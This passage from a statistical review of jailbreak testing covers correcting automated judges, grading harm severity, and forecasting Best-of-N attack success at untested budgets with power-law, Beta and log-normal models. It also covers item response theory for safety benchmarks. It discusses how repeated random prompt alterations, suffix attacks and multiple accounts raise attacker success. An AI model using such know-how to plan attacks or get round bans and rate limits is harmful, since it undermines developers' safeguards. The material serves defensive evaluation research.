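[s² + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from measuring the judge on a limited sample. The denominator magnifies all three, so the standard error grows by 14% if TPR − FPR is 0.88 and more than doubles if it is 0.44. The value of s should allow for repeated attempts on the same request, for instance by resampling whole requests. When the labelled sample is small, Lee and colleagues add one flagged and one unflagged response to each group before calculating, so that a judge with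 no observed errors doesn't look perfectly reliable.

Suppose the true rate is 5%, the judge has a TPR of 90%, and the tester has so many judged responses that s is negligible. The table gives the approximate number of human labels needed for a 95% interval of a given width, assuming the labels are split optimally between harmful and harmless responses.

| Method | Within 2 points either way | Within 1 point either way |
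|---|---|---|
| Judge with an FPR of 2% | 270 | 1,090 |
| Judge with an FPR of 10% | 1,350 | 5,400 |
| People label a random sample, with no judge | 460 | 1,820 |

The better judge reduces the labelling needed by about 40%. With the worse judge, the tester would do better to ignore its verdicts and estimate the success rate from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and for all seven, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected rate. Each combination of model and attack also needs its own labelled sample, so a study of three models and four attacks would need 12.

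When successes are rare, most labels should go to harmless responses. For the judge with an FPR of 2%, the best split is about nine harmless responses for every harmful one. The tester can't know in advance which responses are harmful, but can draw separate samples of flagged and unflagged responses, as Biroli did. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and the tester should weight the results by how common each verdict is in the full data.

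Using the judge's numerical score instead of its yes-or-no verdict can further reduce the labelling needed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that calibrating a continuous score against human labels gave confidence intervals about nine times narrower than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But when the share of positive cases in the labelled sample differed from the share in the test, the calibrated estimate was off by up to 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate had an average bias of less than one point. Continuous scores are therefore a good choice when the labelled responses are a random sample of the test itself, but using them with labels from an earlier study is risky.

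### Reviewing the successes that decide a request

Correcting ASR@N is harder because its error depends on how false alarms cluster within requests, which an average FPR doesn't measure. Having people check the flags that determine whether a request counts as broken is safer. For each request with at least one flag, a reviewer reads the flagged responses in random order until one proves harmful or none remain. In a test with 100 requests and 100 attempts each, the judge scores 10,000 responses, but reviewers need to confirm at most 100 successes to determine ASR@100.

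The amount of manual review needed depends on the judge's precision. If 14% of flags were right and errors were independent, a reviewer would need to read about seven flagged responses to find a real success. At the rate Biroli found on the 20 hardest requests, the reviewer would need to read about 50. This is another reason to keep collecting responses after the first flag, as Schwinn and colleagues recommend.

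A request needs only one confirmed success to count at the last point on the curve, ASR@N, but the earlier points depend on how many of its attempts succeeded. Reviewers can estimate that number by checking a random sample of the request's flagged responses. They should also read some unflagged responses to requests with no confirmed success. Otherwise, the reviewed ASR@N is a lower bound, because reviewers have removed the judge's false alarms but haven't looked for successes it missed.

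### Grading how harmful an answer is

A yes-or-no verdict counts a vague paragraph the same as complete instructions. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader from 2024, instead scores responses from 0 to 1. According to Gao, the StrongREJECT paper found that many attacks with high success rates were "empty", meaning that the model didn't refuse but its answer had little content. Severity is therefore a second dimension of susceptibility, alongside how often an attack succeeds.

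Severity scales don't all measure the same thing. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers graded willingness to help on five levels, from a clear refusal (1) to full compliance (5), and counted level 3, partial compliance, as harmful. Malicious code that would never run could therefore still score 5. MLCommons uses two separate scores from 0 to 2. Legitimization records whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement records whether it gives practical help. For most subjects, a 2 on either score counts as a violation. A response that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement.

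Testers checking whether safety training has worked may care about the model's willingness to answer. To estimate real danger, they need to know whether the answer is useful. Judging usefulness may take a subject expert, since both people and language models can mistake a confident but wrong answer for a correct one.

With graded scores, we can draw a separate success curve for each level. The curve for level 3 shows the share of requests with at least one response at level 3 or higher within N attempts, and the curve for level 5 shows the share with full compliance. Two models may have the same level-3 curve while one almost never reaches level 5. An average score would lose this information. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 1.4 could mean that the model fully complies 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, or that 40% of its responses are indirect refusals at level 2 and none are harmful.

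People agree less on grades than on final verdicts. When nine reviewers scored 40 responses for MLCommons, their reliability was 0.88 for whether a response was a violation, but 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. Grades also need carefully defined boundaries. Bin Safi describes responses that explained how to protect card data when the request was about stealing it. Reclassifying such responses as evasions, along with two other changes made after labelling, raised one judge's non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, but its compliance rate only from 21.8% to 22.0%. Publishing both rates helps readers see whether a difference comes from harmful answers or from the definition of a refusal.

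Even when judges agree, the levels of their scale may not work as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech, mostly on five-level questions. On three of the most severe questions, including those about violence and genocide, the levels didn't form a consistent order from mild to severe, even though agreement on the violence question was high. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging neighbouring levels when this happens. The same check applies to any judge that uses a graded scale, although these data aren't about jailbreaks. If a judge hardly distinguishes level 3 from level 4, separate curves for those levels would suggest more detail than the scores contain.

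## Predicting success at budgets that were not tested

With 100 attempts per request, a tester can estimate ASR@100 directly but not ASR@10,000. Extending the curve requires an assumption about the requests that haven't succeeded yet. After 100 failures, the tester can't tell whether a request has p = 0.005 and will probably succeed within a few hundred more attempts, or has p = 0.000001 and will almost certainly still be failing at 10,000.

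### The first scaling law

Hughes and colleagues found a regularity in their Best-of-N results that seemed to make prediction possible. They plotted −log(ASR@N), the negative natural logarithm of the success rate, against the number of attempts, with both axes logarithmic. For many models the points lay close to a straight line, which means that they followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b).

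Here a sets the height of the line and b sets its steepness. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR@N) by 10^(−b). If b = 0.3, the multiplier is about a half, so a success rate of 50% after 1,000 attempts would rise to about 71% after 10,000. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests still unbroken, so the power law describes how quickly that share shrinks.

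Hughes and colleagues sent their 159 HarmBench requests as text to eight models, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. They also sent them as pictures of text to six models and as speech to four, with up to 7,200 attempts. The steepness b was similar for many of the models, but the height a varied a lot.

When the law was fitted to only the first 1,000 attempts, its predictions of the final success rate were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. This accuracy is useful, since the fit used a tenth of the attempts for text and about a seventh for images and audio. However, the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. The curve for GPT-4o also bent slightly away from the fitted line, toward faster success.

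### Why a power law can appear

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.01, the chance of failing every time is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 5% after 300. A power law shrinks much more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues found in Hughes and colleagues' data that individual requests followed the exponential pattern, even for models whose average across requests followed a power law.

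This happens because some requests are harder to break than others. Easy requests succeed early, so the ones still unbroken are increasingly hard. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are roughly those with p below 1/N, so the unbroken share depends on how many requests have very small values of p.

If the density of p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the share of requests with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b), so the unbroken share follows a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power-law density near zero produces a power-law curve and that, under mild conditions, only such a density can produce one.

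This also explains some exceptions. If no request has p below some minimum, the unbroken share eventually shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues say that this is why success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, since every request had succeeded within the budget. (Hughes and colleagues describe a plateau for Llama 3 after human review, so the two analyses may have used different versions of the verdicts.)

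### A worked example with the Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice for describing how p varies between requests. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

Near p = 0 the second factor is almost 1, so the density behaves like p^(α−1), as a power law requires. To get the unbroken share, we average (1 − p)^N over the distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N simply turns β into β + N, so the average is a ratio of two normalizing constants:

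1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Writing this out gives

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), and therefore

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The same calculation shows how the remaining requests get harder. Among requests that have failed N times, p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + N, so the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + N).

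The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation. The last column shows what would happen if every request had the average p.

| Attempts (N) | ASR@N | Chance that the next attempt succeeds on an unbroken request | ASR@N if every request had p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 7.4% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 2.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 0.38% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 0.04% | 100% |
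| 10,000 | 96% | 0.004% | 100% |

In this example, the first 100 attempts break about three-quarters of the requests, but reaching 99% would take roughly 370,000 attempts. The approximation gives 73% at 100 attempts and 89% at 1,000, so it is accurate enough at the budgets that matter. At ten attempts it gives 33%, which is too low. Feng and colleagues give a correction for small N.

A larger α makes the success rate grow faster with N. A tenfold increase in attempts reduces the unbroken share to 40% of its previous value when α = 0.4, and to 16% when α = 0.8. In one sentence of their paper, Feng and colleagues claim that risk grows rapidly when α is small, which contradicts their own formula.

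The last column also applies to an attacker who doesn't care which harmful request succeeds and picks a new one at random each time. Every attempt then has the average success probability of 9.1%, so the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is 61%. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request has a 41% chance in ten attempts, because that request may be a hard one. A company estimating how often anything harmful will get through should use the higher figure.

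### Fitting the distribution instead of the curve

Hughes and colleagues extrapolated by fitting a straight line to the measured points. Kazdan and colleagues identify several problems with this method. The points on a success curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. Ordinary line-fitting accounts for neither. The early part of a curve can also have a different slope from the rest.

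Suppose the unbroken share after N attempts is 0.8/N + 0.1/N^0.2. It falls from 90% after one attempt to 14% after ten, mostly because the first term shrinks quickly. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts an unbroken share of 0.06% after 10,000 attempts. The actual share is 1.6%, more than 25 times as large, because by then the second term accounts for nearly all of it.

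Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p first and then calculate the curve from it. On simulated data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error in the exponent by about a factor of ten compared with line-fitting. Kazdan and colleagues found a bias in that method, which sorts the requests into bins by success rate and puts too much weight on values of p near zero. They work directly from the counts. If p follows a Beta distribution, the probability of seeing k successes in n attempts on a request is

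C(n, k) × B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β).

This is the beta-binomial distribution. Software searches for the α and β that make the observed counts for all the requests most probable. The method can handle requests with no successes because the formula gives the probability of n failures in a row without assuming that p is zero. In tests on problems that included harmful requests from AdvBench, with 10,000 real attempts at each problem, the method's predictions were much closer to the measured rates than those from line-fitting.

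The two teams also disagree about whether the ordinary Beta distribution is flexible enough. It allows p to take any value up to 1, but for most of the models Schaeffer and colleagues studied, the highest p was much lower, such as 0.01 or 0.1. To get a good fit, they needed an extra parameter for this upper limit, but Kazdan and colleagues found that it didn't improve predictions. Both findings can be true, because success at large N depends mainly on the lowest values of p.

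### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the beta-binomial approach on jailbreaks, using the same 159 HarmBench requests, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B), two judges and three attacks. Two of the attacks are the random letter changes and machine-written suffixes compared earlier. The third, Jailbreak-R1, uses a reasoning model to write prompts. For each of the 12 combinations of model, judge and attack, they collected 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure ASR@1,000 reliably. They then tried to predict that value from 100 attempts per request, drawn from the 10,000.

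Their best predictor takes the measured ASR@n as a starting point and uses only α from the fit:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

In the example with α = 0.4, the unbroken share after 100 attempts is 26.4%. Multiplying it by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.398, gives 10.5%, so the predicted ASR@1,000 is 89.5%, compared with the exact 89.4%. Because the prediction starts from a measured point, it doesn't depend on β and partly compensates when the Beta distribution fits poorly.

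The paper's main results table gives a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, though its introduction gives 1.25. The naive method, which substitutes each request's observed success rate for p, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It is a weak baseline because it predicts that any request with no observed successes will never succeed. Feng and colleagues report that their method also outperformed a stronger baseline, a line fitted to the curve.

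The average also includes some easy cases: in six of the 12 combinations, the true ASR@1,000 was above 97%. In the other six, the mean error was about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 17 for the naive method. The worst prediction was for random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, where the predicted rate was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

Nine of the 12 predictions were too low. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to future work. A developer who relies on a prediction that is too low will think a model is safer than it is.

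The fitted values help explain why the ranking of attacks can change as the budget grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, the suffix attack had an α of 0.16 and a β of 0.44, which imply an ASR@1 of 27%. Random letter changes had an α of 0.37 and a β of 2.14, which imply 15%. But a tenfold increase in attempts reduces the number of unbroken requests by only 31% with the suffix attack, compared with 57% with random letter changes.

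Feng and colleagues also tested whether the Beta distribution fitted the data. It passed in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. The two that failed had unusually many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. A pass shows that the distribution is reasonable where there are data, but a test with 159 requests reveals little about the shape of the extreme tail.

Predicting the number of attempts needed for a given success rate is harder than predicting the rate. In three examples with a target of 95%, predictions based on 200 attempts were off by 4%, 19% and 12%. The calculation magnifies errors because it raises the unbroken share to the power 1/α. With α = 0.4, a 10% error in the unbroken share becomes about a 27% error in the number of attempts.

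### Does the exponent stay the same?

A power law has a fixed exponent, so each tenfold increase in attempts breaks the same proportion of the requests that are still unbroken. Recent work disputes that this pattern holds.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a change from power-law to exponential behaviour. They sampled repeatedly from Llama and OLMo models, with and without text that two existing attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, had added to the request. Without the added text, the unbroken share followed a power law. With it, the share could fall much faster, in a form we can write as

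1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−c) × (1 − p_min)^N,

where C and c are constants and p_min is the lowest success probability of any request. They proved that this form follows when p_min is above zero and the values of p near the minimum have a power-law distribution. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, the exponential factor disappears and the power law remains.

The exponential factor is easy to miss in a small test. With p_min = 0.001, it reduces the unbroken share by only 10% after 100 attempts, but by 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts would badly underestimate the later success rate. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential pattern in Llama 3.2 3B under attack, but a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo 4.5, still followed a power law. They conclude that the pattern depends on how strong the attack is relative to the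 model's safety training.

Biroli argues that there is no fixed exponent in the first place. In Biroli's model, each harmful request has a baseline barrier u, and each random alteration of the request adds another barrier v. A response is harmful with probability

exp(−u − v/T),

capped at 1, where T is the sampling temperature. The baseline u varies between requests according to a normal distribution. The extra barrier v varies between alterations according to an exponential distribution, whose rate also differs from request to request. Five numbers describe everything: an average and a spread for the baseline, an average and a spread for the logarithm of the rate, and the correlation between the two.

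For an attack that gets one response per alteration, the details matter little, and log p is roughly normal across requests. Very small values of p are then rarer than in a Beta distribution, and they become increasingly rare as p approaches zero. The share of requests still unbroken therefore falls more and more steeply on a logarithmic plot, with an exponent that rises roughly in proportion to log N.

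Biroli tested this on 400 AdvBench requests. The table shows the exponent at different budgets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier as judges.

| Attempts (N) | Measured, Granite | Measured, HarmBench | Biroli's model, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
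| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Ten times as many attempts would leave 47% of the unbroken requests still unbroken if the exponent is 0.33, and 13% if it is 0.89. The two judges give different exponents, but the exponent rises steadily under both.

This upward drift in the exponent would make forecasts that hold it fixed underestimate the success rate. Most of the errors reported by Hughes et al. and Feng et al. were in that direction. Suppose 10% of requests are unbroken after 1,000 attempts. If the exponent stays at 0.4, 1.6% will remain unbroken after 100,000 attempts. If it averages 0.5 between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts and 0.7 between 10,000 and 100,000, only 0.6% will remain.

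### The hardest request in a finite list

Biroli's data also showed the sudden change to exponential behaviour, but Biroli attributes it to the length of the list of requests. A test with K requests measures

1 − ASR@N = [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_K)^N] / K.

Once N is large enough, every term except the one for the hardest request is negligible, and the curve becomes a single exponential. This happens on any finite list where every p is above zero, even if the wider population includes requests with p arbitrarily close to zero. The change comes at around 1/p_min attempts, where p_min is now the value of p for the hardest request on the list.

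To check this, Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the general law until its hardest request dominated the curve, and this happened at a larger N in larger subsets. This is expected if the curve departs from the law because the list of requests is finite. If p_min were a real minimum for the whole population, the N at which the departure occurs would stop increasing once the subsets were large enough.

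On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the limit was about 111 attempts when Granite was the judge and more than 10,000, the most tested, when HarmBench was. Nearly all of Granite's flags on the hardest requests were false alarms, so its lower limit mostly reflects judging errors.

Biroli's explanation doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, whose theorem applies to a population with a minimum p. A strong attack could plausibly create such a minimum by making every request easier, and Biroli didn't reanalyse their data or test attacks like theirs. But an exponential tail on one list isn't enough to show that a minimum exists. The subset check is a simple way to look for one.

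The right curve also depends on what the tester wants to know. The exponential tail is real and belongs in the forecast if the tester cares only about the 400 requests on the list, but it is an artefact if the list is meant to represent harmful requests in general.

### How well the log-normal model predicts

Biroli fitted three models to data with N up to 100 and compared their predictions with a separate run of 10,000 attempts per request. The errors are in the base-10 logarithm of the unbroken share, so an error of 0.3 means the prediction was wrong by a factor of two. With Granite's verdicts, Biroli's model had a mean error of 0.09 on both the 3-billion and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, or a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model had errors of 0.22 and 0.29, or factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. A simple power law had errors between 0.15 and 1.30 across both Qwen models and three ways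 of combining the judges' verdicts.

The two papers measure error differently, so this result contradicts Feng and colleagues' results less than it seems to. If the true unbroken share is 2% and the prediction is 4%, the error is only two percentage points, which is good by Feng and colleagues' standard. But the prediction is also off by a factor of two, which is poor on Biroli's logarithmic scale. Percentage points are usually enough for comparing models with middling success rates. The logarithmic scale matters more to a developer who wants to know how many requests will still be safe after a very large attack.

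"N up to 100" also understates how much data the fit used. Biroli collected 300 responses to each of 100 altered versions of each request, for a total of 30,000 responses per request. The results show that the log-normal shape extrapolates better when data are plentiful, but not that 100 ordinary attempts per request would be enough to predict the result of 10,000.

Biroli also fitted the log-normal model to a random half of the requests and used it to predict the success curve for the other half. With the stricter verdicts, which came from HarmBench alone or required both judges to agree, its errors were between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta model. With Granite's verdicts on the smaller language model, its error was 0.46, because one or two requests determined the end of each half's curve. On a second list of 200 requests, the log-normal model was again the most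 accurate with Granite's verdicts. With the stricter verdicts, all the models were about equally accurate, and 86 or 135 of the 200 requests, depending on the verdict used, never succeeded in 1,950 attempts.

The fitted average of −log p was 0.72 for the version of Qwen2.5-7B without safety training (a typical p of about 49%) and 4.40 for the version with it (about 1.2%). The spread also increased from 0.32 to 1.76, so safety training protected some requests much more than others.

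However, these numbers depend on the judge and on the strength of the random alterations. When Biroli replaced Granite with HarmBench as the judge for the 3-billion-parameter model, the typical p fell from 4.6% to 0.15%.

The evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models with safety training went through the 10,000-attempt test. Most experiments added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt, which requires access to the model's weights. Biroli also tested random letter changes, which an outside attacker could make, on one model and 100 requests. The log-normal shape held there too, but nobody has shown that it holds for a large commercial model or for attacks that rewrite the request.

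### Predicting the worst of many requests

A developer may want to extrapolate to more requests as well as more attempts, because a product with millions of users will receive some requests that are much easier to jailbreak than any in the test. The worst case among many requests depends on the highest values of p, whereas success after many attempts depends on the lowest, so a distribution that fits one end well may be useless at the other.

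Jones and colleagues estimate the highest values of p using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. They transform each request's p into a score and take the ten highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the highest scores. They fit that line and extend it to estimate, for example, the highest p in a million requests. They warn that the test may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

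Angell and colleagues use the same theory to estimate the chance that at least one request in a new set will have p above a chosen threshold. They fitted the model to 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used the other 70% to represent requests in real use. This tests prediction only on new wordings of known goals, and results could differ for new kinds of harmful request.

### How far to extrapolate

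The evidence supports extending a curve by about a factor of ten. Hughes and colleagues extrapolated from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 with text, and Feng and colleagues from 100 to 1,000. Longer extrapolations are less accurate. Feng and colleagues' mean error in predicting ASR@1,000 rose from 1.3 points with 200 attempts to 2.3 with 50. Biroli's hundredfold extrapolation worked well, but only on two small models and with far more data per request. A forecast for a million attempts from a test of 100 is better treated as a scenario than as an estimate.

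The number of requests also limits how precise a forecast can be. On a list of 159, each request accounts for 0.6 percentage points, so a forecast of 99.9% success means little for that list. Feng and colleagues' mean error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

For a fixed total number of attempts, the best design depends on how much the tester trusts the assumed distribution. In simulations with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. But ten attempts on a request can barely distinguish p = 0.001 from p = 0.00001, so under this design the estimated share of requests with very small p depends almost entirely on the assumed Beta distribution. A tester who doubts that p follows a Beta distribution needs more attempts per request.

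Since no single distribution has proved reliable everywhere, a report should give the forecasts from several:

- a Beta distribution, which gives a fixed exponent at large N
- a log-normal distribution, which gives an exponent that rises with N
- a Beta distribution plus a share of requests that never succeed, which makes the curve level off below 100%

Feng and colleagues describe the third option for requests that a filter or a firm refusal always blocks. This option can substantially change forecasts for much larger numbers of attempts. For the suffix attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the measured ASR@1,000 was about 75%, and the fitted Beta distribution implies about 92% after a million attempts. But if one request in five can never succeed, the rate can't exceed 80%. A thousand failed attempts at a request aren't enough to tell whether its success probability p is zero or just very small.

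The choice of distribution matters little if the forecasts agree at the budget of interest. If they disagree, the range between them is a better measure of uncertainty than the confidence interval from one fit. Feng and colleagues, for example, allow for error in α when they calculate their interval, but they assume that the Beta distribution is right.

The tester should also check the predictions against the largest budgets. With 1,000 attempts per request, the tester can fit each distribution to 100 of them, predict ASR@1,000 and compare the prediction with the direct estimate. Ideally the prediction and the direct estimate use separate attempts, as in Biroli's comparison, so that the same lucky successes don't affect both. Holding out some of the requests as well shows whether the forecast applies beyond the list.

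Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the next tenfold extension will work. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed in accuracy only after that, so holding out the results at 300 attempts would have given no reason to prefer either.

At very large N, a forecast may mainly predict the judge's false positives, so the tester should confirm successes on the hardest requests before fitting anything.

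### When attempts are not independent

All these forecasts assume that each request has a fixed success probability p and that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to earlier responses, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. Such attacks may raise p as they proceed and so succeed more often than forecast, unless N is the number of complete searches, each started from scratch.

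Even random attacks can violate the assumption. If an attacker alters a request once and collects ten responses to the altered version, all ten depend on how effective that version is. Biroli shows that ten responses to one version are at least as likely to all fail as one response to each of ten different versions. Testers therefore shouldn't use data from one arrangement to forecast the other without a model that distinguishes between them.

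A forecast also applies only to the attack that produced the data. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random alterations alone. Adding a many-shot prompt cut this to 274 attempts, a reduction that no fit to the first attack's results could have predicted.

Defences can break the assumption in the other direction. Suppose a company bans an account after 20 flagged attempts. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, an attacker pursuing one request has a 52% chance of success before losing the account. With five accounts, the attacker gets 100 attempts and a 74% chance, if the company doesn't link the accounts or block the technique after the first ban. The 89% forecast for 1,000 attempts applies only if the attacker can obtain 50 accounts.

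Rate limits have a similar effect. At 50 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days, and the company may change the model or its filters in that time, which would change p. A forecast for a commercial product should state how many attempts an attacker could realistically make before the company responds. If the attacker runs an open model on their own computers, the company can't ban them or change the model, so computing power is the main limit on N.

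## Putting models and attack prompts on one scale with item response theory

Suppose one pupil scores 80% on an easy maths paper and another scores 55% on a hard one. The marks don't show who is better at maths, because they depend on the paper as well as the pupil. Item response theory (IRT) separates the two by estimating each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability together. In a jailbreak test, language models replace the pupils and prompts replace the questions. A model passes a prompt, or item, by responding safely.

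### The two-parameter model

Most of the recent safety studies that use IRT give the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Ability, θ, is the model's position on the scale. Difficulty, b, is the point on the same scale where a model responds safely half the time. Discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. (Neither letter has anything to do with the a and b in Hughes and colleagues' power law.)

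Take an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1. A model at θ = 0 responds safely with probability σ(−1.5), or 18%. The probability is 50% for a model at θ = 1 and 82% for one at θ = 2. If a were only 0.5, the three probabilities would be 38%, 50% and 62%, so the item would be much less useful for telling which model is safer. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same a.

### Estimating everything from one table

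The tester starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each entry is 1 if the response was safe and 0 if it was unsafe. θ, a and b are unknown at first, but for any guesses at their values, the formula gives the probability of each entry, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole table. Software adjusts the guesses until the table is as probable as possible. An item gets a high b if few models pass it, and a high a if the models that pass it are mostly the ones that do well elsewhere.

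Marginal maximum likelihood, a common method, first estimates a and b by averaging over θ, which it assumes follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then holds a and b fixed and finds the most probable θ for each model. The assumed distribution also sets the scale. Without it, we could add 1 to every θ and b and get the same predictions. A θ of 2 therefore means two standard deviations above the average of the models in the study, which may or may not be safe enough for a particular use.

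School tests often have thousands of pupils, but a study of language models may have only 200 models for 5,000 items, which makes each item's discrimination, *a*, hard to estimate. If an item happens to separate the models perfectly, the best-fitting *a* is infinite. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately and took the 25 items with the highest *a* in one half. For AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. With priors added, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, they kept 68%.

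### Comparing models that faced different prompts

Once the items' difficulties are known, a model's θ no longer depends on which items it was tested on. A model that passes half of a hard list can have a higher θ than one that passes three-quarters of an easy list.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) illustrates this with simulated security systems and six kinds of cyberattack. One system, "Fake Secure", faces only the three easiest attacks, while another, "True Secure", faces the four hardest. Suppose Fake Secure has θ = 0 and True Secure has θ = 1. With the simulation's values of a and b, Fake Secure would stop 74% of the attacks it faces and True Secure only 52%. On phishing, the only attack both systems face, Fake Secure would stop 63% and True Secure 91%.

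This kind of overlap is essential. If one laboratory tests five models on one list of prompts and another tests five different models on a different list, a lower pass rate in the second laboratory could mean harder prompts or weaker models, and there is no way to calculate which. Some prompts must be given to both groups of models, or some models must be tested on both lists.

θ is not a rescaled pass rate, even when every model takes the same items. *Position* points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different values of θ if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. At the best-fitting θ (leaving aside the prior), the sum of a over the items the model passed equals the sum the formula predicts. An item with a = 2 therefore counts four times as much as one with a = 0.5. This is reasonable if a really measures how well an item reflects resistance to jailbreaks.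 A reader who cares about the item with a = 0.5 because of the harm it could cause has reason to object.

### Item information and adaptive testing

The information an item gives about a model's ability is

a²P(1 − P),

where P is the model's probability of responding safely. It is largest when P = 0.5, because the tester can't predict the result. With a = 1.5, the maximum is 0.56. If the model is three units above the item's difficulty, P is 98.9% and the information falls to 0.024, so the tester would need 23 such items to learn as much as from one well-matched item.

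Information adds up across items. With a standard normal prior, the standard error of θ is about 1/√(1 + total information). Ten items with a = 1.5 and difficulty equal to θ give a standard error of 0.39. Raising a to 3 lowers it to 0.21.

Adaptive testing uses this to choose items for each model:

1. Start with an estimate of θ = 0.
2. Find the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
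3. Send it to the model and judge the response.
4. Re-estimate θ from all the responses so far.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every item has a = 1.5. The first item has b = 0, and the model responds safely, so the estimate rises to 0.49. The next has b = 0.5, and the model gives a harmful response, so the estimate drops to 0.13. The standard error is still 0.69. The test continues with items with b near 0.13 and skips prompts that this model would almost always refuse.

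### How much testing it saves

Fonseca Rivera and Shah, both independent researchers, and two colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They fitted the two-parameter model to three-quarters of the models at a time and checked how well short tests predicted the remaining models' full scores.

About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on three of the benchmarks, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, at 97–99% lower cost than running them in full. The ranking from ten items had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking. (OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, so a pass there is an answer.)

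Choosing ten items at random would cut the cost by the same amount, but choosing them adaptively gave an error 18–34% lower. With 25 items the error was 4–21% lower, and with 50 items random selection estimated scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing therefore helps most when each response is expensive, for example because an expert has to judge it.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each. They asked how many items it takes to rank ten new models with a rank correlation of 0.90 to the full benchmark's ranking.

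| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Saving | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | – | 0.97 at 3,000 |

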